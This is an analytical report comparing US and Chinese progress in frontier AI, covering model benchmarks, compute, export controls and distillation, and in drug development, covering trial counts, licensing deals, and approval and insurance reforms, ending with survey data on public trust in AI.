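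In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in cyber skills by having models attempt 70 separate hacking tasks and try to break into simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did as well on the separate tasks as an American model released four months earlier, and as well on the networks as one released seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI cautions against applying these figures to other abilities. It also notes that the comparison does not show whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two American models made in April 2026.

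Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the next strong Chinese model, was released in July and did not match the best American models in cyber tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts at writing an exploit, while the best American models did so in about half of their attempts.

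### From Kimi K3 to the end of 2026

On general tests, Kimi K3 looked much stronger. Axios's *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat both leading American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at building the visible parts of websites. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that China had caught up in frontier AI. In Moonshot's own published results, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Fable 5 on 12, according to a count by the blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

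The claim of parity did not last. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third on an index that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compiles from several tests. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that in late November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. That is an American lead of 38 percent, calculated the same way as the 2.7 percent figure for the Arena. Ahmed also cites an Epoch estimate that Chinese models are six to seven months behind, about the average gap before Kimi K3, and reports that they could fall up to nine months behind.

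Lagging behind the frontier matters less when a buyer's task is ordinary. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $48.99 with Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But OpenAI's budget model did it for $4.35, so low prices are not unique to China. In the index tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. A country can achieve wide diffusion by selling cheap models that handle ordinary tasks, without advancing the frontier.

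### Researchers, money and chips

China is ahead on people and far behind on money and chips.

| | United States | China | US figure divided by China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 authors in the Carnegie sample, by workplace | 3,514 | 4,174 | 0.8 |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Share of the world's AI compute owned, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 14 |

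According to The Next Web, Stanford HAI warns that the private investment total probably understates Chinese spending, because the government channels money through *guidance funds*, state-backed investment funds that private databases do not record. Private investment figures also exclude what large companies such as Google and Alibaba spend out of their own revenue.

Uncounted Chinese state money could narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it. China would have needed another $273 billion (about 1.9 trillion yuan) in one year to reach the American figure. That is more than the 1.32 trillion yuan that all levels of its government spent on all science and technology. The comparison is rough because guidance funds also draw on other budgets.

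China's leading laboratories are also small. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* by Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI. She estimates that pay at Chinese laboratories is roughly an eighth of the American level. If that ratio held at DeepSeek, its payroll would be about 1/160 of Anthropic's, though DeepSeek may well pay more than its Chinese rivals.

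Many of China's AI researchers work in universities, and the rest are spread over many firms. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. In November 2025, CAISI noted that more Chinese companies were building models close to the best in the country. China's large talent pool seems to mean that when one laboratory falls behind, another can take its place. However, dozens of laboratories must share a small supply of chips. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

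Estimates of each country's compute differ because they count different things. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips, a share that has fallen over time. It finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* (2026), the Chinese figure includes Huawei's chips and those that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export rules, but excludes smuggled chips. The figure also measures ownership, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, for example in Malaysia.

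Three estimates put American AI compute at between five and about 16 times China's. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), from a bank, cites Epoch and the Federal Reserve for the lowest, which gives the United States 75 percent of frontier AI compute and China 15 percent. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a ratio of ten to one, and *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives about 16 to one.

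American companies have five to 16 times the compute and are ahead by about half a year. The lead may be no larger partly because much of the compute is not used to build better models. RAND argues that compute matters more for deployment, because a country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI "employees" even if its models are no better.

More compute does not reliably produce a better model either. Epoch's speculative estimate is that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about 120 times the 4.2 × 10²⁴ that Moonshot probably used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later. Grok 4 scored only 2.4 points higher on the Epoch index, a lead within the margin of error.

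China's other supposed advantages do little to make up for the shortage of chips. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and extra electricity does not help a laboratory that lacks chips. Qian argues that China's 1.4 billion people do not supply the unrivalled data Allison and Schmidt expected, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content and apps such as WeChat keep outside companies from collecting what their users write. The laboratories of both countries therefore begin training on much the same, mostly Western, internet text. Later training increasingly relies on specialised exercises, some of which Chinese companies still buy from abroad.

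### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the usual example of a Chinese company achieving strong results with fewer resources. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded earlier. High-Flyer had also bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022. This early private funding would not appear in a count of venture deals, and no government fund had picked DeepSeek as a champion. The Hoover Institution study found that DeepSeek's researchers trained mostly in China.

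In December 2024, DeepSeek released a model called V3, and in January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Much of the shock came from a claim that training had cost about $6 million. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which multiplies 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and it excludes earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek had used a tenth of its compute for final training runs, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, its total compute cost would have been nearer $56 million.

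V3 was still efficient. It has 671 billion *parameters*, the numbers that a model learns in training, but uses only about 37 billion of them for each fragment of text. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.4 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a sixth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. An updated V3 scored 11 points higher on the Epoch index than the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

Most of that saving was in line with the trend. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen to about a seventh in the 21 months between the two releases. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, but by less than the stock market's reaction implied.

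Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. He also estimated that Chinese laboratories needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia made by slightly modifying a restricted chip to meet the 2022 rules. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that errors in those rules made the H800 possible and that the chip enabled DeepSeek's rise. If that is right, DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that export controls fail, because the 2022 rules still allowed the chips it used.

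### Export controls as an experiment

The controls are the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much compute matters. A foreign government restricted one input to Chinese AI, while China kept its population, universities and political system. If compute matters a great deal, the controls should have left China further behind than it would otherwise have been.

The restriction has never fully kept chips from Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimates that, despite the rules, they obtained chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100s. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 they bought more than a million graphics cards, normally used for games and design, that perform just under the legal limit. In one case, smugglers moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of restricted chips.

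Renting is the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to restricted chips. American rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to these companies, but when the trip described here was reported, the rules did not stop them from renting the same chips in foreign data centres. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

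Chinese chips only partly replace foreign ones. Huawei's Ascend 910C had about a third of the computing performance of Nvidia's B200, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Memory is another bottleneck. Only about 16 percent of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 contained Chinese memory. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

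Enforcement seems to matter. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. That is good evidence that controls can cut the supply of chips. It is much harder to establish whether they slow the development of Chinese models, because no one can observe how those models would have developed without controls. The lag Epoch measured also ranged from four to 14 months between 2023 and 2025, and that variation could hide an effect of several months.

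China's share of compute fell over this period, but its models did not clearly fall further behind. Compute may matter less than those who stress its importance think. Alternatively, Chinese laboratories may have made up the difference with rented chips, which the ownership figures leave out, and found other ways to keep up.

The Chinese government is willing to accept some shortage of chips to protect its domestic chip industry. When the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips, in January 2026, Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, though Nvidia also profits from those sales. If so, the controls widen the American lead now but will shrink it later. The record since 2022 is too short to show whether he is right.

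### Copying from stronger models

*Distillation* is another explanation for China's progress. A laboratory sends a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and as much of the reasoning as it can get, and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

According to 80,000 Hours, researchers expect China to be about 13 months behind based on compute alone. It also cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap, as much as quadrupling China's chips would.

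If a sixteenfold disadvantage in compute causes a 13-month lag, each halving of compute adds a little over three months. Quadrupling the chips undoes two of those halvings and cuts the lag to six and a half months, the same as the observed lag.

If analysts estimate the effect of distillation by subtracting the actual lag from the lag that compute predicts, they will also credit distillation with everything else that helps Chinese laboratories, including published research, open-weight American models and good engineers. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the papers Chinese laboratories publish.

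Kimi K3's results give some support to both sides. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model is so much weaker at cyber attacks than at other tasks. The public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous cyber requests, so a company copying them would get few good answers to train on. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking skills. Distillation is also a poor explanation for Kimi K3's first place in website building, since imitation alone does not usually put a model ahead of those it imitates.

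A country that relies on copying can stay close behind the leader but will struggle to overtake it, and its progress slows whenever the leader's does. In November 2026, Ahmed reported that tighter rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation were both delaying Chinese models. Both tightened at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the delay which mattered more.

### When AI does part of the research

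Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still supervised that work. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and it used its own models to rate who was leading, so the models were assessing their own role. The company also found no sustained doubling of its research speed.

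The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, a 100-day project would take 74 days, and research would move about 1.35 times as fast. Even on these generous assumptions, AI would have to do half the work to double the speed of research. In practice, people must also check the AI's work, and experiments take as long as the chips take to run them.

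If AI's share of research work keeps rising, the number of researchers in a country will be a weaker guide to how fast its laboratories can work. Suppose laboratory X has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 100 AI researchers of equal skill, while laboratory Y has 800 researchers and 16 times as many chips, enough for 1,600 AI researchers. Counting both people and AI, X has 1,100 workers and Y has 2,400. If each AI researcher then needs only a tenth as many chips, X has 2,000 workers and Y has 16,800. Y's workforce has gone from about twice the size of X's to more than eight times, which is closer to its 16-fold advantage in chips, and X's 200 extra people make little difference.

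X would be even worse off if its models were half a year behind, because its AI researchers would be less capable than Y's. But Y's AI researchers would use chips that its experiments need, so Y would gain less than its headcount suggests.

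## Drug development data and what explains China's rise in biotechnology

Medicine is a fairer test than AI of the claim that a large population helps, because people can contribute to medical research as patients as well as scientists. Drug companies compete for patients the way the leading AI laboratories compete for chips. Biotechnology also includes genetically modified crops and human genome editing, but most of the data on China's rise concern medicines.

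### From a target to an approved medicine

A new drug usually starts with a *target*, a molecule in the body that a medicine could act on to treat a disease. Chemists and biologists look for a compound or antibody that acts on the target, then test it in cells and animals (*preclinical* work). Before giving it to people, the company files an investigational new drug (IND) application with the regulator. Phase I trials involve few people and mainly test for a safe dose. Phase II trials test for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in hundreds or thousands of patients. If the results are good, the company applies for approval to sell it.

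Only about 10 percent of drug projects reach approval (Barwick, Xia and Xia 2026, *From Free Rider to Innovator*), so a count of drugs means little unless we know which stage it covers. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2023, *Improving Regulation for Innovation*) followed Chinese drugs that entered development after 2015. By 2021, 79 percent had reached Phase I, 55 percent Phase II and 34 percent Phase III, but only 15 percent had reached the final application. Many of the rest had not had enough time to get that far.

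### Counts at each stage

The most quoted count comes from Georgetown University's *Over the Past Decade, Early-Stage Drug Innovation Shifted Toward China* (2026), which uses a commercial database to count programmes in discovery, preclinical work or early trials. A programme is one drug for one disease. It reports that China had 829 programmes in 2015, or 8 percent of the world total, and 6,145 in 2024, or 32 percent. The American share fell from 48 to 37 percent.

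The American lead shrank, but the number of American programmes grew from about 5,000 to 7,100 as the world total rose from 10,417 to 18,999. China accounted for about 62 percent of the worldwide increase.

The counting method probably affects each country's share. A drug tested against five cancers counts as five programmes, which favours countries that concentrate on cancer. China ran 55 percent of the cancer trials that started in 2025 and the United States 14 percent, according to Swissinfo's *The numbers behind China’s pharma rise*. The researchers also assign each programme to the country where its originator has its headquarters. BeOne Medicines began in Beijing but is now based in Basel, so its drugs may count as Swiss.

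Trial totals need even more careful interpretation. China's drug regulator registered 5,215 trials in 2025, the first year above 5,000. Cisema's *CDE Releases 2025 Annual Report on the Progress of Clinical Trials* (2026) shows that 2,218 of these were bioequivalence studies, which mostly check that a generic copy behaves in the body like the original. The other 2,997 trials tested new drugs, and 2,171 of those trials were for "Class 1" drugs, the regulator's most innovative category. Among the Class 1 trials, 43 percent were in Phase I and 15 percent in Phase III.

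Broader registries give larger totals, such as 7,100 to 7,700 Chinese trials and 6,200 to 6,300 American ones for 2025, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. The broadest counts are a poor measure of frontier drug development, because they would make India roughly China's equal. Ryan's *Surpassing Milestones* reports that India had 23 percent of the trials on the World Health Organization's registry between January 2024 and June 2025, and China had 24 percent.

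Counts of drugs based on new ideas are smaller and more useful. L.E.K. Consulting's *The New Geography of Biopharma Innovation* (2026) includes only drugs that entered Phase I between 2021 and 2025 with a new target or new combination of targets. The table also uses ITIF's *China's Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026) for trials of the most innovative drugs, and Swissinfo for the home countries of companies behind drugs that went on sale for the first time anywhere.

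| Stage | Count | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to early trials | Share of programmes, 2024 | 32% | 37% |
| Start of Phase I | Programmes with a new target or combination, 2021–25 | about 160 | about 240 |
| Trials in people | Share of trials of the most innovative drugs, 2025 | 30% | 33% |
| First sale anywhere | Share of new drugs by developer's home country, 2024 | 26% | 31% |

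China is at 85 to 90 percent of the American level on three of the four measures and at two thirds on the fourth, which counts new targets. Yet according to BCG's *China's Next Leap in Biopharma Innovation* (2026), China has put more new molecules into trials than the United States every year since 2021. More of China's new molecules must therefore act on targets that other companies had already chosen. Per inhabitant, the United States started about six times as many of the programmes L.E.K. counted as China did.

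That count is the nearest available proxy for the number of *first-in-class* drugs, which work by a mechanism no approved medicine has used before. In September 2026 the Chinese government set a goal of originating at least a quarter of the world's first-in-class drugs by 2030. National approval totals don't measure progress towards that goal. China Daily's *Domestic drugmakers take center stage in development, innovation* (2026) reports that China approved 76 novel drugs in 2025, and quotes an official who said this was more than the United States. Valencia's *2025 NMPA Approvals* counts 120, but includes any medicine new to China, even if it was already sold elsewhere.

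### Licensing deals and sales abroad

Foreign drug companies spend their own money on Chinese drugs, which makes their purchases better evidence of quality than trial counts. In an *out-licensing* deal, a Chinese company sells a foreign one the right to develop and sell a drug, usually outside China. The buyer pays some money upfront and promises more if the drug reaches milestones such as approval or a level of sales. The Mondaq article gives the totals below, which come from PharmCube, a Chinese data company. The last column is each year's value divided by its number of deals.

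| Year | Deals | Maximum value (billions of dollars) | Average maximum per deal (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 2020 | 39 | 8 | 210 |
| 2021 | 43 | 15 | 350 |
| 2022 | 51 | 32 | 630 |
| 2023 | 70 | 35 | 500 |
| 2024 | 94 | 52 | 550 |
| 2025 | 157 | 136 | 870 |
| First half of 2026 | 81 | 110 | 1,360 |

Buyers paid only $7.0 billion of the 2025 total upfront, or about 5 percent, according to PharmCube figures in Valencia's *China's Out-Licensing Deals Bear Fruit in 2025*. The British company GSK's deal with Jiangsu Hengrui for a lung drug and 11 other candidates could be worth $12 billion, including $500 million upfront, PharmaVoice (2026) reports. If one drug in ten succeeded and buyers paid milestones only for successes, the 2025 deals would bring in about $20 billion, roughly 15 percent of the headline total. The real figure could differ a lot, because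 buyers pay some milestones before approval and others only for very large sales.

Upfront payments are therefore the better measure. They rose from $1.1 billion in 2022 to $5.6 billion in 2025, while the number of deals rose from 42 to 93, according to data from the company Evaluate reported in Fierce Biotech's *After 230% deal size explosion, China is no longer the 'bargain basement'* (2026). Evaluate and PharmCube count different deals. Another PharmCube total for 2025, 186 deals worth $137.7 billion, also covers Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, according to PharmaSource's *China Biopharma Out-Licensing Surges to Record $137.7B in 2025* (2026).

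Chinese companies sell foreign rights partly because they struggle to take drugs through late-stage trials and into overseas markets themselves, experts told BioSpace. Most trials in China have no sites in other countries, GlobalData's head of research said at a conference covered by Pharmaceutical Technology. Foreign regulators often want data from patients in their own countries too.

A few Chinese drugs have succeeded abroad. BeOne has three products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its blood-cancer drug zanubrutinib sells for billions of dollars a year and beat ibrutinib, an older drug with the same target, in a direct comparison. Ivonescimab, a lung-cancer antibody from another Chinese company, outperformed the American blockbuster pembrolizumab in a trial in China. Like zanubrutinib, it builds on known biology, since other companies had already developed successful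 drugs for each of its two targets.

In June 2026, Cure, an affiliate of the investment firm Deerfield Management, published a survey of 117 senior Americans in industry and academia that found a similar mixture of strengths (Reuters, in the South China Morning Post, 2026). Respondents rated China ahead in clinical development and supply chains, and the two countries equal in scientific discovery. They rated the United States ahead in capital, commercialisation, talent and scaling up production of experimental products. Reuters summarised the result as China lagging in the quality and commercial reach of its biomedical science. Of the respondents, 85 percent expected the American lead to last ten years or less, and the group rated US funding cuts a bigger threat than Chinese competition. All the respondents were American and many would benefit from more government support, so their answers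 measure reputation.

### The patient pool and the cost of trials

Part of China's advantage in trials is a matter of arithmetic:

months to enrol = patients needed / (hospitals × patients each hospital recruits per month)

Suppose a trial needs 400 patients and has 50 hospitals. If each hospital recruits one patient every two months, enrolment takes 16 months. If each recruits two a month, it takes four. If the last patient then needs a year of follow-up, the trial lasts 28 months in the first case and 16 in the second, so enrolling four times as fast shortens the whole trial by 43 percent.

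Cancer is mainly a disease of older people, and according to L.E.K. Consulting (2025), China has about 220 million people over 65, compared with 60 million in the United States. Citeline's *Enter China* notes that Chinese medical centres can also reach many more trial patients than Western ones. Swissinfo reports a McKinsey estimate that enrolment is two to five times faster in China.

But in 2010 China already had about 1.3 billion people and ran fewer than 8 percent of the world's clinical trials, so the size of its population cannot explain a boom that began around 2016. It can only have amplified the effect of something that changed. A large population also doesn't guarantee easy recruitment. The regulator's first annual report on trials described fierce competition for patients and slow starts, according to Pink Sheet's *First Trials Report Reveals Uneven State of China Drug Development*.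 By 2025 companies took an average of 6.8 months to go from permission to the first patient's consent, about four months less than in 2024, though cancer trials still compete for patients.

Lower costs also don't explain the timing of the boom. According to the Mondaq article, a trial in the most common kind of lung cancer costs $165,000 per patient in China and $296,000 in the United States, so running a 300-patient trial in China would save about $39 million. But Chinese wages were even lower in 2010, when there were few trials. Barwick and colleagues find that domestic firms account for 88 percent of the increase in private-sector trials after 2015, so the boom did not come mainly from foreign companies moving their trials to cheaper hospitals.

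Chinese doctors can also run *investigator-initiated trials*, which a physician starts instead of a company. Such a trial needs approval from the hospital and its ethics committee but does not go through the national regulator's IND review. A company can supply an experimental drug and learn early how patients respond, which saves time and may help it attract a foreign buyer. The main studies of the boom do not estimate how much these trials contributed to it. The regulator's totals for company trials cannot be used to estimate this because they leave out most investigator-initiated trials.

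### Faster approval after 2015

In August 2015 China's drug regulator began clearing a backlog of applications. It had received 8,868 in 2014, completed 5,261, and ended the year with 18,597 unresolved. China copied an American approach, charging companies fees and using the money to hire reviewers. Reviewing staff grew from about 70 to 800 by 2018, and the average wait for a decision on an application to start human trials (an IND) fell from around 500 days to under 100 in 2021. In the United States, a company may start a trial if the FDA has not objected within 30 days.

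Jia and colleagues used the reform as a natural experiment, comparing 109 drug categories before and after it. The backlog had delayed some kinds of drug much more than others, apparently because there were too few reviewers, so the reform shortened waits more in some categories than in others. A category whose wait fell by an extra 227 days (one standard deviation) had about 51 percent more IND applications in 2018–2021, after adjusting for other differences between categories. Because their equation is exponential, the exact figure is closer to 67 percent. Before 2015, applications had followed similar trends in the categories that the reform later sped up more and those it sped up less.

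Applications increased, and the share that led to a registered trial also rose, from 61 to 79 percent. About 44 percent of the additional applications came from companies founded after 2015, which suggests that the delays had kept new companies out.

The reform affected originality indirectly. Jia and colleagues counted a target as new if no drug registered in the United States had used it. Within a given category, companies did not become more likely to choose new targets when approval got faster. But across the industry, the share of Chinese applications with established American targets fell by 9.2 percentage points between 2015 and 2021, and the reform accounts for 3.3 of those points. Most of this came from new companies, which were more likely than older ones to choose new targets.

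Several American executives and analysts gave BioSpace their explanations for China's rise, and none mentioned better regulation. Their accounts are weaker evidence than a comparison of 109 categories, but that comparison cannot show the reform's total effect because it misses any benefit that reached all categories equally.

### Insurance as a market

China's population became a large market for new drugs only when public insurance began to cover them. The insurance already covered more than 95 percent of people, but it paid mostly for cheap generics, so patients had to pay full price for innovative medicines. In 2016 the government began to negotiate with drug companies over the National Reimbursement Drug List, which sets which drugs public insurance covers. A company that cut its price gained access to nearly every patient in the country.

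Barwick and colleagues find that the prices of listed drugs fell by 50 to 60 percent on average, but sales volume rose by 350 percent, so revenue roughly doubled. Cancer drugs gained much more. By 2024 the government was spending over 100 billion yuan a year on negotiated drugs, more than the entire Chinese market for innovative drugs in 2015. However, Barwick, Swanson and Xia (2026) report in *A Double Dose of Reform* that a quarter of negotiations failed.

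Barwick, Xia and Xia compared 332 disease categories to test whether the bigger market caused the boom in trials. Trials grew most where insurance had added the most drugs, such as lung, liver and kidney cancer. Categories that gained no coverage had no increase after 2015. Chinese trials followed the American trend until 2016–2017, when they suddenly diverged from it.

*China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*, a summary by the Stanford University research centre SCCEI, reports that China had 1,004 more cancer trials in 2024 than in 2016. It attributes 439 of them, or 43 percent, to the insurance reform, and 24 percent to scientific publications and returning talent together. Three other policies, including the 2015 approval reform, together explain less than 1 percent. About a third of the increase is unexplained, and investigator-initiated trials and cheaper research services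 may account for some of it.

The 43 percent figure is less certain than it looks. Insurance can only list drugs that exist, so a field with many trials will later have more drugs to list, which may explain part of the correlation. In *Discussion of "From Free Rider to Innovator"*, Ederer (2026) notes that the insurance reform coincided with other reforms and geopolitical shifts. He adds that the researchers relied partly on an AI classifier to judge which trials were novel.

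A second study, by Liu, Lu, Sun and Yang, compared diseases treated with ordinary drugs, which could join the list, with those prevented by vaccines, which could not. It found 0.56 extra trials per disease per year. Xie, in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, objects that vaccines are a poor comparison. Xie also warns that Phase I trials are cheap and companies often abandon them, so a company might start many in the hope that a few succeed, in which case trial counts overstate real innovation.

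Jia and colleagues find that faster approval had a large effect, whereas Barwick and colleagues attribute almost none of the increase in cancer drug development to it. Insurance does not seem to explain Jia's result, because drug categories with larger cuts in waiting time did not gain significantly more insured drugs. The studies could be reconciled if the approval and insurance reforms strengthened each other. A large market is worth less to a company that must wait 500 days to start a trial, and faster approval does little for a company if patients cannot afford its drug.

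Suppose a field has 100 trials a year and either reform alone would double that number. If the effects multiply, both reforms together would produce 400. Of the 300 extra trials, each reform alone would produce 100, and the other 100 would happen only with both. A researcher who adds up separate contributions has to assign those 100 to one reform or the other. Ederer lists additivity among the study's strong assumptions.

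Both reforms came from the central government, so the boom is evidence that the state can help. It acted as a buyer and a regulator, changed the terms for every company, and largely left companies to decide which molecules to develop. Insurers elsewhere could in principle make the same bargain, but a country with one dominant buyer and 1.4 billion people can offer far more in exchange for a price cut.

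### Scientists, contractors and state money

Scientists who trained abroad and returned brought experience that Chinese companies lacked, and the government ran programmes to attract them. Barwick and colleagues found that the number of returnees and China's scientific output both rose steadily, with no jump in 2016, so the two receive only 24 percent of the credit. But a test based on sudden breaks will give too little weight to gradual causes. A company can respond to a new market within a year only if it already has drugs worth testing and people who know how to test them. The German chemists who went to the United States in the 1930s also took a decade or more to have their full effect.

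Contract research firms, which run experiments and trials for other companies for a fee, let a start-up develop a drug without its own laboratories. Under new rules, small companies also no longer needed their own factories, according to Goldman Sachs' *China is increasing its share of global drug development*. Jeremy Levin, who runs the American biotech company Ovid Therapeutics, told BioSpace that building these contractors was an early step in China's strategy. McKinsey estimates that Chinese companies get from early research to an IND application, which seeks permission to test a drug in people, 50 to 70 percent faster than companies elsewhere, which is consistent with Levin's account. But start-ups in Boston can hire the same contractors, and no one has isolated how much the contractors added.

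State funding is harder to measure. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, estimated that the government put at least 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) into biotechnology in 2023, about a fifth of what public insurance spent on negotiated drugs in 2024. The estimate leaves out cheap supplies and other indirect help. Chinese biopharma companies raised about $26 billion in private equity and venture capital between 2019 and 2024, or around $4 billion a year. A 2018 rule change in Hong Kong also let them list on the stock exchange before they had any revenue.

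Barwick and colleagues also compared cities that received special support under Made in China 2025, the government's plan for upgrading industry, with cities that didn't. The number of trials grew as fast in both groups. Subsidies may still have mattered if they reached every city, or if they paid years earlier for the parks and laboratories that companies now use.

### Choosing new targets

Having more patients for trials helps a company find out quickly whether a drug works. It helps much less with choosing which molecule in the body to target, because that depends on understanding a disease that nobody has yet treated in that way. Human trials expose bad targets, so a country that runs more of them learns faster which ideas to drop, but it needs to have ideas to test in the first place.

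China's Phase I trials have moved toward less established targets. In 2011, 97 percent of them used targets from drugs already registered in the United States. By 2021 the share had fallen to 82 percent, close to the American figure of 79 percent. But Jia and colleagues' results barely changed when they removed every target that had never appeared in an American trial, so many of the "new" Chinese targets were ones that companies in the United States were already testing. L.E.K. uses a stricter standard, which may be why it finds a larger gap.

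A company with easy access to patients can profit from a rival's drug target by reading the patent, making a better molecule and reaching the clinic first. Citeline reports that Alexis Borisy, co-founder of the biotech investment firm Curie.Bio, advises companies with novel biology not to publish it or speak about it at scientific meetings, and to delay their patents as long as possible. If many companies took his advice, Chinese followers would have less to work with, but so would every other laboratory that builds on published research.

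## Surveys of public attitudes to risk, and cases where attitudes changed the pace

Drug approvals in China became faster after the 2015 reform because official procedure changed. Kai-Fu Lee and others who credit China with an appetite for risk usually mean the public as well as officials. *Public acceptance of risk* is how far the public tolerates a technology's possible harms, as shown by surveys or behaviour. It matters here only where it changed a decision by a regulator, research funder, company or planning board.

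### What people told the pollsters

The most direct recent comparison of Chinese and American attitudes to AI is in Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). Edelman, a public relations company, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

| Share of respondents | China | Brazil | Germany | United Kingdom | United States |
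|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI | 87% | 67% | 39% | 36% | 32% |
| Embrace its growing use | 54% | 35% | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Reject its growing use | 10% | 24% | 42% | 46% | 49% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least weekly | 60% | 61% | 38% | 37% | 37% |

"Trust" here means choosing one of the top four points on a nine-point scale, and "embrace" means choosing one of the top two on a five-point scale. Even in China, at least a third of respondents trusted AI without embracing its spread. Edelman also asked respondents whether generative AI would leave people like them behind. In the poorest quarter of households, 65 percent of Americans and 36 percent of Chinese thought so, compared with 47 and 21 percent in the richest quarter.

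In 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries, not including China, and asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a median of 34 percent mainly concerned and 16 percent mainly excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at about half of adults, compared with 19 percent in India and 16 percent in South Korea (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025).

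Pew Research Center found that no more than 30 percent of adults in any country surveyed were mainly excited about AI, even where concern was low. At least 54 percent of South Koreans must therefore have been equally concerned and excited or given no answer. India's low level of concern may reflect limited awareness, since only 14 percent of Indian adults had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half in the United States, Germany, France and Japan. Many Indians may not yet hold views firm enough to survive a local controversy.

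*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 57 percent of people in emerging economies trusted AI, against 39 percent in advanced ones. Acceptance was higher in both groups, at 84 and 65 percent, so people can evidently accept AI without trusting it much.

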